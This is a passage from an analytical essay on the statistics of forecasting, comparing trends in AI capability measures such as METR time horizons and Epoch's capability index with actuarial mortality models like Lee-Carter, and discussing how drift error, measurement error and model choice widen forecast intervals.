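This error can only suggest acceleration, never a slowdown. If every laboratory improves at a steady rate, one can overtake the leader only by improving faster, so each change of leader makes the frontier steeper. But the frontier cannot rise faster than the fastest laboratory. If the frontier's slope exceeds the earlier slope of every laboratory, at least one of them must have sped up.

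Totals behave similarly, but change more gradually. Todd finds that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so growth in their combined revenue has been moving towards tenfold as Anthropic's share rises. This can happen even if neither company's growth rate increases. If the two rates stay at 3.5 and 10, the total grows 4.2-fold in a year that Anthropic starts with a tenth of the revenue and 6.8-fold in a year that it starts with half.

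The best score also tends to rise with the number of laboratories near the front, because each one is another chance of a lucky result. If equally good laboratories' scores vary around their true level with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of two will on average be 1.1 points above that level, and the best of five 2.3 points above. On the ECI, that difference equals about a month of recent progress, which is too small to explain the acceleration.

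### Anthropic's acceleration

Following a single laboratory removes the problem of changing leaders. METR did this in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which covers both public and unreleased models.

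Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the earlier Anthropic scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

The pseudonymous language-model writer nostalgebraist offers a third reading in a comment on the assessment, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. In this reading, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two, but at different times. OpenAI's speed-up came with reasoning models in 2024 and put it in the lead, so the whole frontier appeared to accelerate. Anthropic's came in late 2025. If the frontier had doubled its speed twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as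 before 2024, and it is not. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's speed-up is just the one from reasoning models, arriving late.

Epoch AI's scores for public models allow a rough check. OpenAI's best score rose by about 3 points in the 17 months after GPT-4, then by nearly 8 within five weeks with the release of o1-mini. Anthropic's best score shows no such break in 2024, rising at 12 points a year from February to October and at 13.5 points a year over the following eleven months. The table continues the comparison, with each rate calculated as the rise in the best score divided by the time between the dates.

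| Points a year | End of February 2024 to end of September 2025 | End of September 2025 to 9 June 2026 | End of September 2025 to 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 | 22.4 | 16.9 |
| OpenAI | 15.0 | 16.9 | 12.7 |
| All developers | 14.8 | 18.0 | 13.5 |

The middle column ends on the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its highest-scoring public model in the data, so it tends to overstate Anthropic's progress. The last column includes nearly three more months, in which nobody set a record. In both columns, Anthropic sped up and OpenAI changed much less. This supports the claim that the two breaks came at different times. It may also explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when all developers were included, since OpenAI's earlier jump is already in the baseline period.

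The late-arrival explanation fits less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model Anthropic released in February 2025, scored 7.5 points above the company's previous best, but the record rose by only 5 points in the next seven months. For this explanation to hold, Anthropic must have adopted the method early and expanded it much later. That is possible, since a company can release a reasoning model long before it puts most of its effort into training that way, but public scores cannot show when the effort increased.

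Differences between Anthropic's model lines offer another cohort explanation. Claude Mythos Preview belonged to a new, more capable line, separate from the existing Opus line. Anthropic placed it 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, but placed Opus 4.7, which came out later, only 1 point above. An analyst who combines Opus and Mythos models in one series could mistake the step between the two lines for faster progress.

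dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos. The points still needed a steeper slope after it, 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes a similar point about recursive self-improvement (RSI), the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. The public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no change of pace, but the internal models added by METR could not. Allowing for the jump makes a moderate difference to a forecast. Over a year, a pace of 1.9 produces nearly two years of progress at the old rate, while 1.63 produces about twenty months. The error bars on the individual scores are large enough that either could be right.

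METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Bot Mutiny notes that METR also thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. So nostalgebraist could be partly right about how the acceleration began even if METR is right about what sustains it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also finds it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

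Outsiders cannot fully assess METR's figure of about 80% because of Anthropic's redactions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how productive researchers would have to be for that figure to be correct. Cotra took no part in METR's assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

The calculation starts from two sources of progress, computing power and better algorithms. If they contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double total progress. If algorithms had contributed twice as much as compute, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, and if the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour. Researchers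 would then need to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10, because ideas become harder to find as the easier ones run out.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated range of 4 to 9. The agreement is weak support for the calculation, because people judge their own productivity poorly and the range depends on the assumptions used. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power for experiments, the range would fall to roughly 3 to 5.

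The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was late to expand a method that OpenAI already used, its new pace should hold for a while, and OpenAI has no reason to speed up again. If AI assistance is the cause, other laboratories with capable research agents should speed up too, and the pace may keep rising. The table shows no clear second acceleration at OpenAI. That counts somewhat against a general effect, but the scores stop on 1 September 2026 and include no GPT-6 model. Another year of releases from both companies should make the question easier to answer.

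### Released models do not age

Actuaries can measure a birth cohort's death rate every year for as long as its members live. They have measured the rate for people born in 1931 at ages 50, 60, 70 and 80, and each time they could compare it with the rates of dozens of other generations alive that year. A trained AI model stays the same after release, although better tools can improve its performance and a new test can revise its score.

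Without an age effect, the exact identification problem disappears, but AI forecasters still struggle to separate the effects of model generation and release date. The two are almost the same variable when one generation quickly replaces another, and even the changes in slope that actuaries can detect may be due to either. Separating them requires models of both generations released in the same months. More benchmarks cannot replace this overlap, and developers have little reason to keep building the older generation just to provide it.

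Cohorts are also less useful for forecasting AI than for forecasting mortality. An actuary in 2002 knew that the people aged 80 in 2011 would be those born in 1931, and had decades of data on them, but nobody in 2026 knows which training approach will produce the best models of 2029. The slope for reasoning models can be used to forecast progress only while developers keep using that approach, and it gives no information about the next one.

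Laboratories make better groups for separating cohort effects from changes over time. Several release models in the same months, and each releases many models over time, so a forecaster can compare their trends directly. Differences between laboratories may still be short-lived, because competitors can copy a training method, while a person's birth year is fixed.

A forecaster could therefore extend each laboratory's record separately and take the highest at each date. In the year from 9 June 2026, OpenAI's record would rise to about 177 at its pace of 15 points a year. Anthropic's would reach about 175 if it returned to its earlier pace and 185 if it kept the faster one. The forecast for the frontier is then 177 or 185, depending on whether Anthropic's acceleration lasts. This 8-point gap equals about seven months of progress at Epoch AI's rate for reasoning models, and a single line through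 the past records would not show it.

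## Uncertainty in the estimated trend and in the measurements

Projecting OpenAI's record to 177 and Anthropic's to 175 or 185 assumes that each laboratory's pace is known. A forecaster has to estimate the pace from a short run of data, and any error in that estimate throws the forecast further off with each year projected. The data contain errors too. Deaths are easy to count, but the number of very old people is hard to establish, and a time horizon depends on METR's estimate of how long each task takes a person.

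### How the error in the slope grows

A random walk's drift, estimated from n yearly changes, has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. This error comes entirely from past shocks.

A forecast h years ahead adds the estimated drift h times. That multiplies the error by h and its variance by h², which gives h²σ²/n. The h future shocks contribute another hσ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add:

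hσ² + h²σ²/n = hσ²(1 + h/n).

A forecaster who treats the drift as known includes only the hσ² term in the forecast variance. The full interval is wider by a factor of √(1 + h/n), which depends on the forecast horizon relative to the length of the record, not on how volatile the series is. The table also gives the actual coverage of a nominal 95% interval that ignores the error in the drift.

| Years of data | Years ahead | Widening factor | True coverage of the narrow interval |
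|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 1.22 | 89% |
| 40 | 60 | 1.58 | 78% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.73 | 74% |

A 60-year forecast is normal for actuaries. Liu and Yu (2011) note in *Assessing and extending the Lee-Carter model for long-term mortality prediction* that many annuities need forecasts of 60 years or more, and that the US Social Security Administration normally forecasts up to 90 years ahead.

These figures still assume that the forecaster knows σ, which matters little with 40 yearly changes but a great deal with four. In the earlier example of five annual time horizons, the yearly steps were 2, 0, 1 and 3 doublings, and the random walk's 95% interval four years ahead ran from 6.9 to 17.1 doublings. Including the error in the drift widens it to between 4.8 and 19.2. Allowing for the error in σ as well, by replacing 1.96 with the 3.18 that Student's t-distribution requires for four observations, gives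 0.4 to 23.6. The series already stands at 6, so this interval includes AI agents losing nearly all their ability. That is implausible, but ruling it out takes knowledge beyond the four yearly steps.

### What the Lee-Carter interval left out

The original American forecast, as Rodríguez reproduces it, put the mortality index in 2050 at −33.3, plus or minus 10. That width accounts only for future shocks, since 1.96 × 0.652 × √61 is 10.0. The data from 1933 to 1987 supply 54 yearly changes, so including the error in the estimated drift multiplies the width by √(1 + 61/54), or 1.46, to give plus or minus 14.6. The interval also then includes zero improvement for about the first 16 years of the forecast, up from 12.

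The usual way of applying the model encourages this omission. As Liu and Yu describe it, the forecaster fits the model once, then treats the age values a and b as constants and projects the index with a single estimate of the drift, so only the yearly shocks remain random.

One remedy is the bootstrap, which imitates having had a different history. The forecaster draws n yearly changes at random from the n observed ones, allowing repeats, and calculates a new drift from them, then simulates a future using that drift and a fresh set of shocks. The forecaster repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the simulated values as the interval, which includes error from both the estimated drift and the future shocks.

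Liu and Yu used the bootstrap to add the drift's uncertainty to Lee-Carter forecasts of life expectancy. They tested the model on simulated populations, with 40 years of data and 10,000 scenarios for each set-up, and on real data from countries including Sweden, Canada and the United Kingdom. Besides coverage, they checked where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution. If the stated probabilities are right, about a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of their forecast distributions. If too many fall at both ends, the intervals are too narrow. Liu and Yu concluded from the simulations that including uncertainty about the drift was very important to getting the probabilities right.

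A bootstrap of a very short series, however, understates the uncertainty in the drift because it can only resample the observed changes. For the changes 2, 0, 1 and 3, the bootstrap standard error of the drift is 0.56, while the usual formula gives 0.65. With 40 changes, the two would differ by about 1%.

Liu and Yu also replaced the average yearly change with the median, so that an epidemic at one end of the data could not distort the slope. This improved their forecasts, but it would be a bad way to extend a series of AI records. In most months no model sets a record, so the median monthly change is zero and the method would forecast no further progress.

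### Adding outside knowledge

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a range of plausible values for the drift and the shock size, called a prior, and narrows it using the data. Each simulated future then draws both values from the narrowed range. Pedroza (2006), in *A Bayesian forecasting model*, fitted Lee-Carter this way to death rates for American men from 1959 to 1989 and forecast the 1990s. The intervals were wider than those from the usual method. The variance formula predicts some widening, since error in the drift alone adds 15% to the interval's width when thirty yearly changes are used to forecast ten years ahead.

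The prior matters more when the record is short. Suppose a forecaster looking at the four AI steps already believed, from other evidence, that the drift was about 1.7 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The data give 1.5 with a standard error of 0.65. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The new interval is narrower than one based on the data alone, mostly because of the forecaster's earlier belief.

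An actuary can base such a prior belief on rates of mortality improvement in dozens of countries. The choice is less clear for an AI forecaster, who could use the cost records of other technologies but has no guarantee that AI belongs in that group. AI forecasters can therefore use the Bayesian method, but they mostly lack the kind of evidence that makes it useful in mortality work.

### Two years of time-horizon growth

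*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* applies a Bayesian model to METR's results. Every task has its own difficulty, which depends partly on how long it takes people, and every AI model has an ability that follows a trend over time. The paper fits all of this together, so uncertainty about difficulty carries through to the trend. METR instead fits the horizons first and the trend line afterwards. If growth is exponential, the estimated doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1.

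That seemingly narrow range leads to very different forecasts. It implies 4.7 to 6.5 doublings in 24 months, so horizons would grow 26-fold to 90-fold. Over four years, they would grow about 680-fold to 8,000-fold. According to the reanalysis, its intervals are too narrow because it treats the human time for each task as known.

METR calculated its interval for the doubling time since 2023, from 107 to 161 days, by resampling groups of tasks, then tasks, then attempts. The interval describes how much the estimate might change with a new set of tasks. It does not include how much the estimate might have changed if developers had been luckier or unluckier in those years, which is the uncertainty about drift that actuaries measure with σ²/n.

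Suppose a lasting shock moves the best time horizon one doubling above or below its trend in a typical year, and the record covers three years. The standard error of the drift is 1/√3, or 0.58 doublings a year. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the 95% intervals for growth over two years are as follows.

| Uncertainty included | Growth over two years |
|---|---|
| Slope, from the Bayesian reanalysis | 26-fold to 90-fold |
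| Slope, from three years of a random walk | 10-fold to 230-fold |
| The same slope, plus future shocks | 4-fold to 570-fold |

The shock of one doubling is an assumption, but not an implausibly large one. In METR's January 2026 estimates, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version had one of 3.6 minutes. A doubling time of 4.3 months would have produced nearly two doublings between them. Some of that shortfall may be measurement error, which would make the last interval in the table too wide. A forecaster who quotes only the first interval should at least state the assumption of a steady trend.

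### Narrow intervals in a scaling law

Researchers have more data for loss, but one of the best-known fits, the Chinchilla scaling law (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), still had intervals that were much too narrow. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data points from a graph in the original paper and refitted the formula. They found that the published version fitted these points badly, and that intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had probably used fewer than 500. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, the published intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 35.

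The original team traced the poor fit to an optimisation routine that had stopped too early. This could also explain the narrow intervals, which came from a bootstrap. If the routine stops near its starting point for every resample, all the resamples give nearly the same estimate, and the spread between them reflects little of the variation in the data.

The refit raised the loss floor E from 1.69 to 1.82 and changed the other constants too. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion word fragments, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.94 and the refit predicts 1.97. With ten times as many of each, the predictions are 1.81 and 1.89. The original formula therefore predicts that a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.12, while the refit predicts a reduction of 0.09. Taken literally, the refit also means that no amount of compute would reach a loss of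 1.81, although the floor is itself uncertain. The two versions differ by 0.04 near the largest models in the data and by 0.13 at the floor, so checking them against existing models would not have revealed most of the disagreement.

Poor reporting makes such errors hard to find. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling, 45 of which fitted a power law. Most left out details needed to reproduce the fit.

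### When the latest value is the least reliable

So far the shocks have been real events. Now suppose that each recorded value also contains an independent measurement error with standard deviation τ. If the forecaster takes the slope from the first and last values and starts from the last, the forecast variance increases by

τ² × [(1 + h/n)² + (h/n)²].

Suppose the slope is estimated from the first and last values, and each value has an independent measurement error with variance τ². With 40 years of data and a forecast 20 years ahead, these errors add 2.5τ² to the variance of the forecast. With two years of data and a forecast four years ahead, they add 13τ². The error in the last value contributes most because it affects both the slope and the starting point of the forecast.

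An error that is the same for every value does much less harm than one that changes over time. It cancels out of the slope and adds only τ², however far ahead the forecast goes. For example, a population count that misses 3% of 90-year-olds every year makes their death rate too high by a constant proportion but leaves mortality improvement correct.

Errors in population counts at high ages can grow over time, because people counted by mistake become a larger share of a cohort as its real members die. If a population estimate drifts upwards until it is 5% too high after ten years, the measured death rate will be about 5% too low, and the data will show about half a percentage point too much improvement each year. Mortality in England and Wales improved by only about 0.5% a year in the late 2010s, so an error of that size could have doubled the apparent rate of improvement. The problem is worst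 above about age 85, where the groups are small and shrink quickly.

Demographers can partly remedy this by counting backwards once everyone born in a given year has died. The number alive at 90 is the number who later died at 90 or older. This needs only death records, which are usually more reliable than population counts. For generations with living members, demographers have to estimate the number of survivors, often from data on earlier generations. The most recent figures therefore remain the least certain, and a random walk forecast starts from them.

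Forecasters can also fit a curve to death rates at younger ages and extend it to older ages. *Longevity Risk and the Consequences for the Actuary* (Plomp, 2009) shows that Dutch death rates in 2006 rose almost exponentially between ages 35 and 85, as the actuary Benjamin Gompertz proposed in 1825. Other curves flatten at the highest ages. If the death rate is 10% at age 85 and rising by a tenth with each year of age, an exponential curve reaches 42% at age 100, while an S-shaped curve with the same level and slope at 85 reaches 35%. Both curves may fit the data below age 85 almost equally well.

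METR has a similar problem at the upper end of its task set. The newest models succeed at most of the tasks, so their estimated time horizons depend on a few long tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. The comparison with old-age mortality is an inference, but in both fields forecasters rely most on the end of the data where measurements are least reliable.

### How long a task takes a person

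Human completion times are uncertain because METR has only a few attempts at each task, and no successful attempts at some. Fithian reports that 29% of the 228 task lengths are expert estimates rather than averages of measured times. Among tasks of eight hours or more, METR had human measurements for only 5 of 31.

METR's sensitivity analysis of March 2026 estimated that about 80% of individual human attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fell within a factor of four. A task that an expert estimates at eight hours could therefore easily take two hours, or thirty.

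These errors inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the longest recorded task lengths are more likely to be overestimates, just as the top scorers in an exam are more likely to have been lucky. To estimate the inflation, the analysis added noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but hardly changed the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. METR puts the likely correction for frontier models at about 30% but cannot rule out anything from zero to 60%.

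Because the correction applies only to the newest models, it would also flatten the trend. Suppose it lowers the latest horizon by 30% and leaves the value three years earlier unchanged. The doubling time calculated from these two values lengthens from 4.3 to 4.6 months. A forecast two years ahead then falls by 45%, because it starts 30% lower and grows more slowly.

Other errors make the estimated horizons too low. For example, METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that half the people fail can look quicker than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raised time horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either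 direction.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. This is expected, because mistiming all the tasks in the same direction raises or lowers the whole line. METR thinks its times are probably too long in general, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does the same work in their job, but this should have little effect on the slope.

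ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, an error that might matter more. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with those for easy ones. The newest models' horizons would then be too low, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one.

### The curve behind a single horizon

METR's horizon estimates also depend on the curve it fits to successes and failures. Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure unintentionally penalized steep curves. A shallower curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. For the strongest models, that length is close to that of the longest tasks in the set, where few results constrain the curve. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

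Better results can also lower a model's estimated horizon. Under the fitted curve, a strong model almost never fails a very easy task, so even a few such failures flatten the whole curve considerably. METR tested this by changing every result of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. METR (2026) had already noted that better results on the tasks a model rarely solves can lower its 80% horizon.

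Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable alternative curves. Giving every AI model's curve the same steepness produced the best predictions for tasks left out of the fit. Fithian confirmed this, finding that a shared steepness did better than METR's separate ones on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. Actuaries similarly know that estimating fewer parameters from limited data often gives better forecasts.

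The choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve. Excluding the tasks that METR had made public cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changed most other models' horizons by no more than 10%. Claude's drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and the high scores seem to be genuine.

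Horizons at 80% success are even less certain, because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. For example, a model might have an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty, but a 95% chance on the easier half of tasks and a 45% chance on the harder half. Its success rate on a task picked at random would then be only 70%.

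For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR originally reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts it at 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for a random one. Assuming exponential growth, the paper forecasts a one-month horizon at 80% success in February 2029 for a task of average difficulty, but not until October 2030 for a random one. A statistician who works with METR replied that another Bayesian model, which treated tasks with guessed lengths separately, gave recent models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

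### Running out of tasks

Adding long tasks can narrow the intervals, at least for a while. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But a few weeks later, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, 5.5 times its central estimate, although no task in the set was longer than 30 hours. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

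Such wide intervals make forecasts hard to score. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a January forecast with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours for the best horizon at the end of the year. On a logarithmic scale, that forecast has a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 doublings, compared with roughly 0.9 for the February measurement of Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon of a model already released was therefore about as uncertain as the forecast for ten months later. The coverage of forecast intervals means little when outcomes are measured this imprecisely, whereas an actuary backtesting a national forecast usually knows the death rate to within a few per cent, even at age 85.

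METR's November 2026 update included longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models in one task had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and in another they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A computer can check whether a program works, but scoring an evaluation design requires human judgement, so disagreement between graders becomes a further source of error.

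Kinniment and colleagues mention the growing difficulty of measurement in the update's title, and the labor required is probably one reason for it. Four people attempting a 40-hour task need 160 hours of skilled work, about a working month, to measure that one task's length. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the labor needed to time a task at the frontier doubles just as fast. With only one attempt per task, METR's task lengths would again often be wrong by a factor of two or three.

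## Uncertainty about the form of the model, and how intervals were widened

Every interval so far depends on a choice of model. The formula for error in the drift assumes a random walk, and METR's range for the doubling time assumes steady exponential growth. Suppose a 95% interval contains 95% of outcomes when the model has the right form but only 50% when it doesn't, and the form has an 80% chance of being right. The probability that the interval contains the outcome is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%, or 86%. A forecaster can check the 95% by simulating the model, but can't get the 50% or the 80% that way.

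### The price of choosing a model

Richards and Currie (2009), in *Longevity Risk and Annuity Pricing with the Lee-Carter Model*, calculated how much the choice of model could affect the price of an annuity. They fitted versions of the Lee-Carter model to death rates in England and Wales from 1961 to 2006, then priced an annuity paid to a 60-year-old man until he died or reached 90. The original version projects the mortality index from its average past change. Another smooths the index and extends the slope at the end of the smoothed curve, which gave faster projected improvement.

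| Cost of £1 a year | Central estimate | 5% chance of costing more than | 5% chance of costing less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lee-Carter | £13.22 | £13.55 | £12.85 |
| Smoothed index | £13.55 | £13.88 | £13.16 |

An insurer using the original version would consider £13.55 a cautious reserve, with a one-in-twenty chance of falling short, but one using the smoothed index would expect it to fall short half the time. Richards and Currie put the usual pricing margin on such an annuity at 4–5% of the premium, so switching versions could raise or lower the calculated profit by about half.

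The gap is larger for extreme outcomes. European regulators were then proposing that insurers hold enough money to survive a permanent 25% fall in death rates. That reserve had a 0.2% chance of being too small under a near-copy of the original version, and a 13.3% chance with the smoothed index.

Which version gave wider intervals depended on the data, so an insurer could not play safe by always using the same one. The smoothed index gave much wider intervals for the national population, but narrower ones for a smaller set of insured men. The smaller data set needed heavy smoothing, which left a simple trend and a narrow interval around its extension. Richards and Currie warn that this can give "an illusion of certainty". A forecaster with little data cannot detect a complicated pattern, so they fit a simple one and get a confident forecast.

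The same warning seems to apply to time horizons. A dozen AI models are too few to reveal a shape much more complicated than a straight line, so the lack of a visible curve is a poor reason to be confident that the trend will stay straight.

### Adding variation inside the model

Li, Hardy and Tan (2009), in *Uncertainty in Mortality Forecasting*, attribute the Lee-Carter model's narrow intervals mainly to its rigid structure. They relax that structure by allowing for differences between individuals of the same age in the same year.

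Suppose a model expects 2,500 deaths in one age group in one year. If everyone in the group faces the same risk, chance gives the count a standard deviation of √2,500, which is 50 deaths or 2%. If differences missing from the model also typically move the group's death rate by 4%, or 100 deaths, the variance becomes 50² + 100². The standard deviation rises to 112 deaths, which makes the interval more than twice as wide.

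In American and Canadian data, the extended model fitted better than the original and gave wider intervals. But the variation it adds is independent for each age group and year, so it does not accumulate, whereas the forecast error from a wrong slope grows every year. The correction should therefore help more with forecasts of next year's death rates than with forecasts thirty years ahead. Adding scatter to each AI model's score on each benchmark would be the equivalent correction and would have the same limitation.

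To project life expectancy for every country, the United Nations had to relax a different assumption, that of constant drift. Few countries improve at a constant rate for long, because life expectancy tends to rise slowly where it is very low, faster at middling levels and more slowly again where it is high. Adrian Raftery and colleagues developed a Bayesian model in which the expected gain depends on the level a country has already reached. A curve with six adjustable numbers describes this relationship. Each country has its own six numbers, but the model treats them as draws from a worldwide distribution, so the projection for a country with a life expectancy of 70 can also use data from countries that passed 70 decades ago.

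Each simulated future uses one plausible curve for the country and adds random shocks. Uncertainty about the curve makes the interval wider than one around a single best-fitting curve. Information from other countries narrows it, especially if the country's own record is short. But all the curves belong to one family, so the interval does not account for the chance that the whole family is wrong.

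Records from separate AI laboratories are a poor substitute for records from separate countries, because the laboratories copy one another's methods and buy similar chips.

### Averaging two forecasts

Model averaging allows for more than one family of models. The forecaster gives each model a weight and draws that share of the simulated futures from it.

Take two forecasts with equal weights, means m₁ and m₂, and variances s₁² and s₂². The mean of the mixture is halfway between m₁ and m₂. Outcomes from the first forecast have an average squared distance from that midpoint of s₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²/4, which is their own variance plus the squared distance from m₁ to the midpoint. The same holds for the second forecast with s₂². Averaging the two gives

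variance of the mixture = (s₁² + s₂²)/2 + (m₁ − m₂)²/4.

The first term is the average of the two variances, and the second is the variance between the means.

In the annuity example, the intervals imply standard deviations of about £0.21 and £0.22, and the means are £0.33 apart. The combined variance is 0.047 + 0.027 = 0.074, so the standard deviation is £0.27, about a quarter more than in either version alone. Averaging the ends of the two intervals would miss this increase, because the result would be no wider than the wider of the two.

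Averaging accounts only for disagreements between the models included. Richards and Currie also tried a version that smoothed the responses at each age but left the index alone, and its annuity prices were almost identical to the original's. Adding it to the average with equal weight would reduce the standard deviation from £0.272 to £0.265, although it contains almost no new information. It would also pull the central estimate towards the original version, because that version would in effect be counted twice.

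### Testing the intervals on past data

Wider intervals are an improvement only if they bring coverage closer to the stated probability. *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* (2008), a working paper from the US Social Security Administration, tested coverage in 16 countries. It fitted the Lee-Carter model to each country's data up to 1979, simulated 20,000 futures for 21 age groups, and checked later death rates against the 90% intervals. It repeated the test, adding one year of data each time, with forecasts up to 25 years ahead.

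| Lee-Carter's 90% intervals | Coverage of death rates at 65 and over | Coverage of life expectancy at birth | Average width for life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 24% | 94% | 3.8 years |
| England and Wales | 32% | 92% | 5.5 years |
| Japan | 38% | 100% | 2.5 years |
| Germany | 59% | 62% | 3.1 years |
| United States | 76% | Nearly 100% | 2.5 years |
| France | Nearly 100% | 100% | 10.0 years |

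Coverage at ages 65 and over was below 80% in 14 of the 16 countries. For life expectancy at birth, it was above 90% in 13 countries, and usually 100%. So the same model, fitted to the same data, gave intervals that were too narrow for death rates at older ages and too wide for life expectancy.

France shows why coverage alone is a poor measure of an interval's quality. Its data began in 1899 and the test included both world wars, which probably explains the very large simulated shocks. An interval ten years wide will nearly always contain the actual life expectancy but gives a pension planner little guidance.

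*Point and interval forecasts of mortality rates and life expectancy* (Shang, Booth and Hyndman, 2011) compared ten methods related to Lee-Carter, for men and women in 14 countries. Each method made one-year-ahead forecasts for 1975 to 2004, with 80% intervals. On average, every method's intervals for death rates were too narrow. The original Lee-Carter method's intervals contained about 24% of men's death rates and 16% of women's.

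The Hyndman-Ullah method did better, with about 56% for men and 55% for women. It smooths death rates across ages and uses six indices instead of Lee-Carter's one. Its forecast variance has four parts. Two correspond to those in Lee-Carter: error in the projected indices and variation the indices don't explain. The other two are error in the smoothed average and noise in the recorded rates. A version that gives more weight to recent years came closest to 80% for death rates. But its intervals for life expectancy were too wide in all 28 populations, and in 21 of them all 30 outcomes fell inside the intervals.

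Lee-Carter's own intervals for life expectancy were too wide in most countries in the Social Security test, even one to five years ahead, but Shang and colleagues found them too narrow in 26 of 28 populations. The starting point may explain part of the difference. Shang and colleagues started the original method from its fitted death rates, which in an earlier American evaluation had made life expectancy wrong by 0.6 years from the outset. The Social Security version started from the latest actual rates. An error of that size matters a great deal one year ahead, when the interval is still narrow. An actuary therefore needs to know how the forecaster applied Lee-Carter before assuming that its coverage is good or bad.

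Shang and colleagues also found that starting the data in 1950 usually improved the central forecasts one year ahead but made the intervals worse. For men's death rates, the coverage of the Hyndman-Ullah method's intervals fell from 56% to 34%. The post-war decades were a better guide to the trend but were unusually calm. This supports the approach of van Berkum and colleagues, who took the slope from the latest period and the size of the shocks from the whole record. AI forecasters cannot easily copy this approach, because the time-horizon record contains no equivalent of a war or an epidemic.

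### How one model errs both ways

Life expectancy combines death rates at all ages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they did in Japan. Lee-Carter's central forecasts were too low for 96% of death rates below age 65 and too high for 77% of those above it. Only 36% of death rates across all ages fell within their 90% intervals. But the typical error in life expectancy was 0.4 years, and all 276 life expectancy outcomes fell within their intervals.

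In Lee-Carter's simulated futures, errors at different ages do little to offset each other. A shock to the model's single index moves mortality at every age together, so a future with unexpectedly high mortality among the young also has it among the old. The interval for life expectancy can therefore be too wide even when the intervals for individual ages are too narrow.

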